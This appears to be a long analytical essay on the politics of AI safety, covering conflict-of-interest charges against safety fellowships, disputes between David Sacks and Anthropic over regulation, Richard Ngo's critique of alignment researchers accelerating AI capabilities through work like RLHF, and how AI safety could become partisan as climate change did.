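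The Examiner also quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complaining that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". This is a loose description of people on a philanthropic fellowship. It is also unclear what "the industry" would want from Banks's bill, which would cost chipmakers foreign sales but help American AI companies that need chips. But Stretton's main objection is that fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funder has an interest. That objection applies even if no fellow has done anything wrong, just as a judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict of interest even if she would rule fairly.

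This is the kind of reasoning Ngo describes. Stretton judged the arrangement by the influence it gave the funder, and Horizon replied largely by describing its intentions. The case also shows that a small programme can attract a lot of suspicion. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. According to Lazzaro, five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 26 times as much, though on many subjects besides AI. One reason may be that fellows work on the senator's staff, with whom lobbyists have to request meetings.

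### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. A big company might welcome an expensive rule, for example, because its smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

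Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

A week after the attack, Amodei gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He points out that SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had supported, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols but exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic says it proposed an early version of the exemption. Amodei adds that tens of thousands of start-ups are Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense.

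The exemption is good evidence that Anthropic wasn't trying to crush start-ups, because a company with that aim would be unlikely to ask for it. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over medium-sized rivals. If complying cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company just above the threshold but only about 0.07% for Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at $7 billion a year. But publishing safety protocols probably costs much less than that, and Sacks offered no evidence in his post that Anthropic's fears were fake. A company can sincerely fear a danger and also profit from the rules it recommends.

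*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the argument resumed in August 2026. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei himself hadn't addressed it. Baker's story is second-hand, and nobody has produced a recording or a named witness.

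Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down the leading companies, itself included, and give smaller ones an advantage. He granted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing. Sacks answered that a regulator would create long queues of models awaiting approval, like the queues at American motor vehicle offices. He summed up the disagreement as Amodei thinking advanced AI is "too powerful to distribute" while he and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

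Kahn pointed out that a rule can favour big companies somewhat and still be worth having. Restaurant chains probably find it easier than small cafes to comply with food safety laws, but San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with the laws. So even a partly correct charge of regulatory capture doesn't show that a rule is bad. If outsiders should discount Amodei's stated motives because he runs an AI company, they should also discount those of investors who might profit from fewer rules.

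By September officials were attacking effective altruism as a whole. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission", as Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Hegseth's complaint was openly about power, but the public didn't obviously share it. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini also thinks that hostility to AI grew after the campaign began, so the public may have moved closer to the movement's views while officials were attacking it.

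A month later the criticism came from the other side, after Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the main bill already before Congress and thought it put Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the draft would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would override some state laws.

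Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that policymakers had asked to see the company's existing proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted this reply and rejected it, arguing that by circulating a bill, a company tells Congress what it would settle for.

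Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting strict rules that would crush its rivals, while safety advocates accused it of wanting weak rules for its own benefit. Both inferred Anthropic's motives from how the rules would affect it. The safety advocates also objected that the bill would make dangerous models harder to stop, which would be a flaw regardless of Anthropic's motives.

### What cooperation would require

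Ngo recommends putting more weight on legitimacy. He thinks outsiders are less likely to see work as a bid for power if it informs the public or keeps power from becoming too concentrated even after AI matches people at most mental work. He doesn't go into detail, but the fellowship shows what this might involve.

Horizon could publish who pays each fellow's salary, where the fellow worked before and which bills the fellow worked on. That record would have answered the Examiner's question about Banks's bill. Disclosure would also help with newer suspicions. In September 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of the company were backing organisations that warn about AI. Reporters have less to expose when a group states its funding at the top of every briefing.

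But disclosure doesn't make anyone less dependent on a donor. Horizon says that its donors span the ideological spectrum. According to the Examiner, though, it received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, both backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife.

A more thorough solution is for Congress to employ its own experts. It had an office for assessing new technology until Newt Gingrich's Republicans closed it in 1995. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding it. Zwetsloot agrees that government needs its own permanent expertise and that fellowships can't replace it in the long term. A funder who supported this would have to accept that Congress might hire people who think fears of extinction are silly. But supporting it without choosing the advisers would be convincing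 evidence of the funder's good faith.

Ngo also recommends caring more about whether decision-makers are competent and less about whether they already worry about AI. He expects the evidence to persuade more people as AI improves, and nearly everyone would lose if AI displaced humanity. A safety organisation might therefore prefer to hire an official who has managed an emergency over an enthusiast who has read widely about alignment.

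The recommendation works best for dangers that threaten everyone. A general who wants to use AI to seize power doesn't share everyone else's interests, and competence makes him more dangerous. Competent people also need institutions that will listen to them. The *Twitter thread on politics of AI safety* argues that an institution's official line can survive even when few of its members still believe it, because anyone who contradicts it comes under pressure. If so, protecting officials who report bad news may matter as much as hiring competent ones.

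In a later addition, Ngo warns against seeing it as one's job to "ensure" that AI goes well. Someone who thinks this way will want to control other people, because they might otherwise ruin her plan. Her attempts at control backfire, which makes her more worried, so she seeks even more control. Ngo recommends instead making contributions that improve the odds of a good outcome if the rest of the world cooperates.

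A policy researcher who wants to ensure success might try to get her allies appointed to run a new AI agency. If she only wants to contribute, she can write a testing standard that any competent agency could use and publish it early so that opponents can find its faults. Anthropic might have met less resistance in October if it had done the same with its draft bill. This approach is riskier when time is short, because other people may ignore a good standard. Ngo is relying on them to become worried soon enough.

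Legitimacy and competence can also conflict. Some bills in Congress would have the government license independent organisations to evaluate AI models. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) reports that people involved in the drafting told him the rules might exclude evaluators that take money from funders linked to AI companies or that hire people who have recently left one. He fears that this could rule out METR and Apollo Research. This is hearsay, and the drafts may change. But such a rule would write one of Ngo's defence mechanisms into law, since it would apply to honest and dishonest evaluators alike. It could also exclude many of the people who best understand how to test the most advanced models.

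### Would the resistance have come anyway?

Some opponents would fight AI regulation no matter how politely the field behaved. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Investors who expect a law to cost them billions will still oppose it even if its supporters disclose their donors.

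This limits what Ngo's remedies can achieve, but they could still affect people who haven't taken a side. A senator who hears that safety advocates are secretly running Congress may check who pays her staff, and the accusation will do more damage if the answer surprises her.

A LessWrong reviewer later gave Ngo's post a score of zero, while accepting its factual claims. The reviewer argued that Ngo and many of his readers had badly underestimated how hard it is to keep an issue from dividing the parties once voters care about it. In the United States, party loyalties have become closely tied to social identities, so the reviewer expects any prominent issue to become partisan unless the country adopts something like proportional voting. Advocates would then face a trade-off between getting enough attention to pass laws and avoiding polarisation, even if they were more cooperative.

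Polarisation doesn't fully explain these cases, even if the reviewer is right about it. Stretton criticised a programme that placed fellows with both parties, and safety advocates turned against Anthropic over a bill they thought too weak. The review is a good reason not to expect legitimacy to keep AI out of party politics. But the reviewer goes too far in calling the post basically irrelevant to how the field should act, because advocates in a polarised country still have to persuade people in their own party and officials who belong to neither party.

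The post makes a weak prediction. It gives no dates and doesn't say how much resistance a given action will provoke. Almost any criticism of the field could count as a defence mechanism, and a lack of criticism could mean that nobody has noticed the field's power yet. Politico's report on the fellows came before the post, so it can't confirm the prediction. The Examiner's investigation and the attacks on Anthropic came afterwards, but more criticism was easy to expect, since Lazzaro had reported in 2023 that critics were already sceptical of AI executives who said they supported regulation.

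Ngo's account implies that explaining one's good intentions will do little to stop the attacks. Sacks repeated his charge ten months after Amodei said that Anthropic and the administration wanted the same things, which fits this account. But a commercial or political opponent would have ignored the statement too, so this is hardly decisive evidence.

A better test would separate the power advocates stand to gain from the cost they impose on their opponents. Suppose an AI company and a parents' association campaign for the same testing law. The law would cost the industry the same whichever of them succeeded, so opponents who care only about money should fight both equally hard. If Ngo is right, the company should meet more suspicion, including from people with no money at stake. Nobody seems to have made this comparison. Until someone does, the post is more useful as advice about how advocates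 look to outsiders than as a prediction of what outsiders will do.

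## Working inside AI companies and criticising them

In 2024 Ngo warned that the safety community sought too much power. In August 2026 he added that it had been too timid towards people who already had power. He made this case in two essays, both called "What just happened?". The first is a history of the alignment community, and the second (Ngo, 2026) follows its researchers into OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

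Ngo argues that alignment researchers did much to advance the most capable AI systems, and that the term "alignment research" lost most of its meaning in the process. If he is right, researchers who avoided political fights and wouldn't criticise a company still influenced who built powerful AI and how soon, because they gave the company their work and their good name. Ngo worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI for much of this period, so he is partly describing his own conduct, often from memory.

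### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers from a model and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike saw RLHF as a step towards scalable oversight of systems more capable than people. Irving had proposed one method for such oversight, in which two AIs debate in front of a human judge.

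Early experiments used the method to teach simple behaviours to agents in toy environments. Applying it to language models required models good enough to learn from the feedback. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model capable of "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". He led the effort to scale up to GPT-3, which he justified partly as a way to help alignment research. As Ngo understands it, Irving supported this strategy and Christiano opposed it.

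OpenAI then used human feedback to make GPT-3 follow instructions, creating InstructGPT. Another project, WebGPT, let a model browse the internet. Ngo recalls that John Schulman, who worked on WebGPT, argued that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and that several alignment researchers joined him. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling everyone involved that this was a poor reason to work on WebGPT.

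ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used much of WebGPT's code and techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher on the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT grew faster than any earlier product and drew many billions of dollars into AI.

Something similar happened at DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant to study how to align it. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* says such work solves the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for".

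This history shows that people who cared about alignment built important parts of ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT needed RLHF. In a retrospective that Ngo quotes, Christiano says the effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had just trained the model on examples of good dialogue. Ngo answers with OpenAI's finding that its labellers preferred a small InstructGPT model to one more than 100 times its size, which he takes to have already been trained on good examples. But OpenAI's announcement calls the larger model just GPT-3, the company's name for the model before any such training, so the comparison probably shows the combined effect of training on examples and RLHF.

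Beth Barnes, who founded METR, suggested that the small model had also learned those labellers' tastes. Ngo conceded that allowing for this could greatly reduce the model's advantage. He still finds it suspect that Christiano, who had worked on the InstructGPT paper, didn't discuss its result when he assessed how much RLHF had mattered.

It is also unclear how much RLHF did for alignment. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* quotes the company as admitting that its "current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence", because people can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Ngo says RLHF was supposed to lead to more principled oversight, but that this has mostly never arrived. However, one commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, a critic of the AI companies, had praised an early RLHF paper for measuring how the method broke down when pushed too hard.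 Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been "a reasonable bet at the time".

### Why the work seemed harmless

Ngo blames a style of reasoning, common in effective altruism, in which a researcher asks what would change if she stayed out and everyone else carried on. If a rival would soon build the same system, helping to build it seems to do little harm. But by 2022 many of the likely rivals were also alignment researchers who were reasoning the same way.

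Suppose three companies could each release a chatbot that starts a race, and each has enough safety-minded staff to stop the release. Each group of staff expects another company to go ahead within six months, so it counts the harm of its own company's release as six months of lost time. If no company outside these three would have released such a chatbot for three years, the three groups together have made the world lose three years, although each group's six-month estimate was right. Nobody knows how much time has been lost in reality, but one commenter who disagreed with Ngo thought the safety community had brought AI progress forward by two to four years at most.

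Ngo thinks people can't honestly estimate what would have happened without them when money and prestige depend on the answer. There are always many possibilities, and they can pick the one that excuses what they want to do. In the earlier essay, quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, he uses "jumping down the slippery slope" for a related habit, in which people treat an outcome as so inevitable that contributing to it hardly matters, and so help to bring it about sooner.

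Another justification was the "overhang", the danger Critch described, that unused computing power would build up until someone learned to use it all at once. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and make the eventual catch-up more abrupt. Ngo objects that people applied this argument to whichever part of AI progress they wanted to speed up, and assumed that something else would hold progress back. He recalls accepting the argument from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would add to the computing power that faster progress was supposed to use up.

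A commenter defended the original idea by pointing out that it concerns how fast AI improves once it becomes dangerous, not when it becomes dangerous. If AI reaches that point in 2027 rather than 2031, the world will have fewer chips, so further progress should be slower and people should have more time to study nearly dangerous systems.

This works only if starting early doesn't also bring forward the building of chips and data centres, and the investment that followed ChatGPT suggests it does. Another commenter expected AI to improve itself fastest when hardware spending was growing most steeply, which would make the attempt to use up the overhang about as badly timed as possible. Even Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and defends much of Christiano's reasoning, wrote that the overhang arguments seemed "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

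### Reluctance to criticise

Weak arguments last longer when nobody wants to challenge the people making them. While writing the essay, Ngo discovered he had once strongly downvoted a post about the community's attitude to AI companies. He thinks he did it because he feared alienating OpenAI.

A commenter who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 said that staff guided researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism and to talk about health or climate instead. According to the commenter, changing this took months of internal campaigning, and the resistance came from middle layers that didn't understand the technology well, not from the top.

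Ngo also faults Christiano for not criticising OpenAI publicly while he worked there. Ngo says he did no better himself and singles out Christiano only because Christiano was so influential. Christiano's published test of integrity is to choose as if everyone will learn what kind of person makes that choice. Ngo thinks this is reasonable between individuals but leaves out a common problem, which is that outsiders may trust a company because its safety researchers haven't complained, without knowing that those researchers would never do so.

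Ngo calls the overall pattern pessimization, a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. The stated goal here was to advance alignment faster than capabilities. He says he can't reliably work out whether speeding up AI has been bad for the world. But he is confident that neither people who pessimize nor communities that don't hold them to account can be trusted with great power.

Whether the field has pessimized depends on the baseline. Suppose that what people know about alignment, by the time AI reaches its present abilities, scores 30 on some scale. It would have scored 10 without the safety community, and 50 if every member of that community had refused to work on capabilities. One commenter under *What just happened?* argued that the natural comparison is with 10, which makes the field a success. Another preferred something like 50, since refusing was an obvious alternative.

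"Pessimization" seems too strong a term for the field as a whole, because reaching 30 when 50 was possible is a serious failure but not the opposite of the goal. The term more plausibly describes particular projects that drew safety researchers into making AI more capable.

### Other explanations

Some readers thought the same history could have happened without timidity or self-deception. One reader of the first essay suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially when AI systems were weak. The reader also thought that telling people how important advanced AI would be was bound to draw some of them into racing towards it, either because they didn't believe the warnings or because they hoped to win and use their influence for good.

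If so, the field may not have had a much better option. But that doesn't explain why people kept calling the work alignment, since a researcher who tries to advance alignment and ends up advancing capabilities can say so.

Wei Dai, a long-standing member of LessWrong, argued that early alignment researchers were poor strategists before any company could tempt them. By his account, MIRI planned for years to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team that might include just one philosopher. Ngo replied that the plan at least began with theoretical research, which did little damage when it stalled. That is a fair defence of MIRI, but Wei Dai's point is also a problem for Ngo's remedy, because braver and more honest people can still choose a bad strategy.

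Others emphasised incentives. *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* argues that OpenAI was always likely to put capabilities before safety, because people seldom turn down huge profits and power. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", described under Ngo's essay how his own research group held back in early 2023. Its members realised that language models were limited by having no space to write out their thoughts, and discussed other ways to make them more capable, but published none of it. "The point is you get ~zero credit for steps not taken," he wrote. The group struggled to keep people and raise money, though its funding improved in 2026.

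Kulveit gave the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for his integrity. Kokotajlo has an audience partly because he joined OpenAI and then left to warn about it. If he had been more far-sighted and never joined, he might have remained unknown.

Ngo answered that groups which reward restraint will do better in the long run, even if they stay small. But Kulveit expects most people's beliefs to drift towards whatever pays, and small groups also have to pay salaries. One reader suggested penalising people for harmful work, since anyone can claim to have refrained from something. Funders could partly do both, for instance by paying a group to describe in confidence the results it chose not to publish.

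The safety community may also have had less power than Ngo thinks. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists fights over OpenAI's direction and counts only two victories for the safety side. In one, OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept special authority over safety when the company restructured, but only after pressure from former employees, Nobel laureates, campaigners and two state attorneys general. If winning a dispute inside a company takes support from half the staff and only 5% care enough, a few more courageous individuals won't change the result. The post suggests recruiting more people who share the concern, or pledges that take effect only once enough employees have signed.

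### Ngo's three standards

Ngo wants people to use three standards when they decide what to work on, whom to fund and whom to trust.

Ngo asks people to choose as if they were also choosing for many others. Colleagues may copy a researcher's decision, and people with similar beliefs may reach the same decision independently. In the example of the three companies, each group would have to consider what happens if all of them go ahead. Ngo compares marginal reasoning to an investor's promise to stay in a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts. He thinks someone who followed his rule would be less likely to join an unethical organisation to limit its harm, or to race "because we're the good guys".

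The rule can also support the opposite choice. One commenter imagined that everyone who worries about AI had left the companies, so only people who don't worry remained to build it. Another noticed that this was Ngo's own test, with a different answer. People who follow the rule consider what would happen if many others acted as they do, but they still have to predict the consequences, which Ngo says they do badly.

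Ngo also wants people to state publicly, in advance, which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit it later if those beliefs turn out to be wrong or their reasons change. For example, a researcher might write that she will stay at a company as long as it doesn't release a model more capable than any rival's. If it did, her colleagues could ask her about her statement. Ngo thinks such a statement from Anthropic would have made it easier for employees to respond when the company began advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. This is his most practical proposal, because outsiders can check whether people follow it without guessing at their motives.

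Finally, he expects people of integrity to sometimes move away from money, prestige or power. He cites MIRI's policy of keeping its research private by default. He gives Christiano and Irving limited credit for leaving AI companies for government, because government is another kind of power. A commenter pointed out that Christiano had first left OpenAI for a small organisation doing theoretical research.

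Ngo retracted another of his examples. He had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the "scaling laws" paper, which showed how predictably language models improve with more computing power, data and size. A commenter replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and another had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo said he had inferred Amodei's view from Amodei's position as team leader and senior author. The correction also weakens an earlier passage, which still treats the paper's release as evidence that Amodei wasn't following a sensible plan.

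Ngo recommends giving up prestige and money, though he gained both at DeepMind and OpenAI, and he agrees that this should make readers more sceptical of him. He also says he deserves little credit for leaving OpenAI, since he left mainly because the company dissolved the team he worked with.

### The case for staying inside

Marks gave the fullest defence of safety work at companies. He told Ngo that he follows much the same policy as Christiano and Leike and would change it if their work had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced that it had. He thinks alignment research will always help companies sell AI, because many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment faults. So showing that alignment work sped up AI isn't enough to condemn it.

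Marks also argued that things could be much worse, since today's AI systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, partly because they refrain from it. They could also have turned out to be useless for work that is hard to score, such as investigating why another AI misbehaved. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but thought most of this was luck.

Some researchers have become much more optimistic about current methods. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article argues, however, that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. If Dalrymple is right, the methods that Ngo calls a distraction have done much of what their developers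 hoped. But his estimate is one expert's opinion, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from people inside companies.

Marks offered a comparison with engineers who improve the aim of weapons to spare civilians, knowing that this also helps their army fight. Ngo liked the comparison and extended it. He imagined that a movement to prevent the First World War had sent its leading members to work on such weapons, and that their success had attracted huge investment in arms. Every engineer in the arms industry could then claim to be working for peace, and the movement could no longer tell which of them were sincere.

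Marks defended only some reasons for working at an AI company. He advised against joining one just to help it beat its rivals, and thought METR, Britain's AI Security Institute and the companies' own safety teams were better choices. He also doubted the case for joining to gain political leverage, since employees will lose influence as AI does more of the research. He has found Anthropic's leaders generally responsive to good arguments, but added that if they had tricked him, "they'll likely trick you too".

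A company can lose political influence by holding back a product. According to Amodei, Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT and didn't release it for fear of speeding up the AI race. Ngo gives the company credit for this. A commenter wondered whether it had been a mistake, because a company more worried about safety might otherwise have become the household name and gained the influence that OpenAI now has.

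"Pragmatisation is the Way Forward", a September 2026 reply to Ngo's essay, agrees that the field failed because it was naive about power, but argues that he repeats the mistake by offering better norms as the solution. It argues that even a flawed regulator has more effect than a blog post with better norms. It proposes that part of the field keep doing independent intellectual work while other parts deal with governments and investors on their own terms. Those other parts could learn from people who have regulated nuclear power and biotechnology, and look for rules that companies can accept and officials can enforce.

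This is a good objection to relying on norms alone, since a company can ignore a blog post. But on Ngo's account, alignment research went wrong by adapting to what companies and investors would accept. The two proposals work better together. Officials can enforce a rule whatever the company's intentions, but they need people inside the company to tell them when it breaks the rule.

### What silence from inside a company means

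Employees may keep quiet even when nobody threatens their jobs. The commenter from DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalled under Ngo's essay that an employee who caused public controversy would get a stern email or a meeting, and closer monitoring of what they said afterwards. The habit of keeping quiet can last. In 2026 the same commenter mentioned DeepMind's distrust of rival companies but wrote that this training was still too ingrained for them to say much more about it.

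A company can have good reason to control what its staff tell outsiders, but outsiders then learn less from the staff's silence. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a company has a serious safety problem, and that its staff would speak up 80% of the time if there were a problem and never if there weren't. If nobody speaks up, the outsiders should lower their estimate to about 17%. If fear of the consequences means that staff would report a problem only 20% of the time, the outsiders should lower their estimate only to about 44%.

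A company that wants outsiders to believe its safety claims has its own reason to protect employees who speak frankly. It could agree in writing with an evaluator on what staff may disclose, and let someone outside the company review any dismissal that involves those disclosures.

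## How AI safety could become a partisan issue

A legislature could require AI companies to protect employees who report safety problems. But most American laws need votes from both parties, so safety advocates worry about polarisation, in which people's positions on an issue come to follow their party or ideological identity. The LessWrong reviewer who dismissed Ngo's post expected this to happen to any issue that American voters care about. AI safety may well polarise, but polarisation takes several steps, and not all of them have happened yet.

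### How an issue becomes partisan

*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, argues that small groups of officials, committee members and interest groups handle most issues most of the time. The members of such a group, which the book calls a closed policy subsystem, treat their issue as a technical matter and change policy a little at a time. When a disaster, or a campaign that gives the issue a new moral meaning, brings in outsiders, policy can change suddenly. One of the book's main cases is nuclear power, which sympathetic officials and companies promoted for years until critics persuaded courts, other committees and the public to see it as a danger.

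Sudden change sometimes divides the parties. Americans mostly discussed gun control as a way to prevent crime until 1977, when activists took over the National Rifle Association at its convention in Cincinnati and shifted its focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending gun rights. Some states later let people carry guns without a permit, while others let courts take guns from people who seem dangerous.

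AI was close to being a closed subsystem in Congress as recently as 2024. House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats that year, and all 24 backed its recommendations, according to NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. Don Beyer, a Democratic member, called it "a really fun experience".

Polarisation starts when voters and politicians pay more attention to an issue. Once that attention gives a bill a chance of passing, the people who would lose from it have a reason to organise against it. For example, the industry super PAC Leading the Future made the sponsor of New York's AI safety law its first target, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

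Once party leaders take positions on AI bills, many voters judge the bills by who supports them, because few voters read them. In December 2025, Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*). A Republican voter with no view on state AI laws could come to oppose them because Trump does.

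Over time, most supporters adopt their party's position, and a few who care a lot about the issue change parties. After that, a legislator who compromises may lose a primary election to someone who promises not to, and leaders have a reason to take even firmer positions.

### Votes in a divided chamber

An invented example shows how partisanship can affect a bill. A chamber has 100 seats, split evenly between two parties, and a bill needs 60 votes, as most bills in the US Senate do in practice. While few people are paying attention to AI safety, 70% of each party would vote for an AI safety bill, so it would pass with 70 votes. Once AI safety becomes a major issue, 96% of party A and 20% of party B would vote for the bill, so it would fail with 58 votes.

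| | Low salience, 50–50 | High salience, 50–50 | High salience, 56–44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes from party A | 35 | 48 | 54 |
| Votes from party B | 35 | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 70 | 58 | 63 |
| Does the bill get a vote? | Rarely | Yes | Yes |

The quiet bill would pass easily, but leaders rarely find time for it. If it has a 5% chance of getting a vote each year, it will wait 20 years on average. The prominent bill gets a vote but fails by two. Greater prominence therefore helps advocates only if they can keep enough support in the less friendly party, which here means 12 of its 50 members, or 10 if all of party A votes for the bill.

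In the last column, polarisation is the same but party A has 56 seats, and the bill passes. On the morning after the midterms, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats. If they all agreed, they would need only four Republican votes.

So a party can sometimes win a partisan fight, but its victory is less secure. Overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is 67 votes in this chamber if everybody votes. The quiet bill's 70 supporters would be enough here, but the partisan bill's 63 would not. If party B later won control, it would also have more reason to repeal a law that most of its members had opposed.

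### What happened to climate change

Climate change went through all of these steps in the United States. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In the 1990s a global treaty to limit emissions became a real possibility, and opponents organised. *Defeating Kyoto* (2003), by the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap, describes how conservative think tanks promoted a few sceptical scientists, who became prominent in congressional hearings after Republicans won Congress in 1994.

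Voters took longer to divide. In *A Widening Gap* (2008), Dunlap and McCright report that in 1997 roughly half of the supporters of each party thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did.

Even then, compromise seemed possible. Both presidential candidates in 2008 wanted to cap emissions. The following year the House passed a bill to do so by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favor, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2010 Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary by a wide margin. He had angered his voters over other issues too, but colleagues could easily conclude that climate policy was politically dangerous.

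Industry money and conservative think tanks only partly explain Republican scepticism about climate change. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared several decades of news coverage with public opinion and found that this scepticism was associated especially with messages from Democratic politicians. If they are right, many Republicans became sceptical partly because they kept hearing about climate change from people they already opposed.

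Some AI safety advocates think they repeated this mistake. They took technical proposals to the Biden administration, which issued an executive order on AI in 2023. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In their view, Republicans had hardly considered these ideas before and turned against them because Biden had adopted them.

But an advocate who met Republican staff in 2025 found them open to reducing catastrophic risks and mostly waiting to learn Trump's position. The advocate's remedy was to endorse a bill only once it has sponsors from both parties. That wouldn't stop an industry from organising, but it would make it harder for either party to treat the bill as belonging to the other. It would also give the less interested party a veto over what advocates support, which is a serious drawback if time is short.

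### Doing only the politics the mission needs

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, draws a different lesson from climate change. It describes a hypothetical astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies to Congress, appears on television and founds an institute to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be right, but people will start to wonder how worried she really is about the asteroid.

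The essay argues that "AI safety is politics," since nobody can ask governments for treaties or limits on computing power without taking part in politics. It calls this "load-bearing" politics and everything else, from housing to the Middle East, "hobby politics". Hobby politics uses up the movement's shared credibility with people who don't already agree.

The essay proposes that safety organisations take no positions on other subjects, that people in more public roles keep quieter about their other causes, and that the movement recruit champions in both parties. It argues that a universal message isn't enough, because climate change became polarised even though almost everyone wanted to save the planet for their children. It adds that opponents will always try to break up cooperation between the parties.

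The asteroid story combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that having other causes makes people doubt the astronomer's sincerity. A reader questioned this with the example of Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, who posts about many subjects and still leaves no doubt that he fears climate change. The second is that her opinions on zoning will put off people who disagree with them. This is more convincing, but the essay doesn't measure how many people are put off, or whether they include anyone whose vote matters.

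It also blames climate activists for taking up every fashionable cause, and so confirming what the fossil fuel industry was telling Republicans, but it offers no evidence that this made much difference. In Merkley and Stecula's study, Democratic politicians seem to have put Republicans off by talking about the climate itself, which the cause needed them to do. If the main problem was who was speaking, activists wouldn't have helped by staying silent about other causes such as housing.

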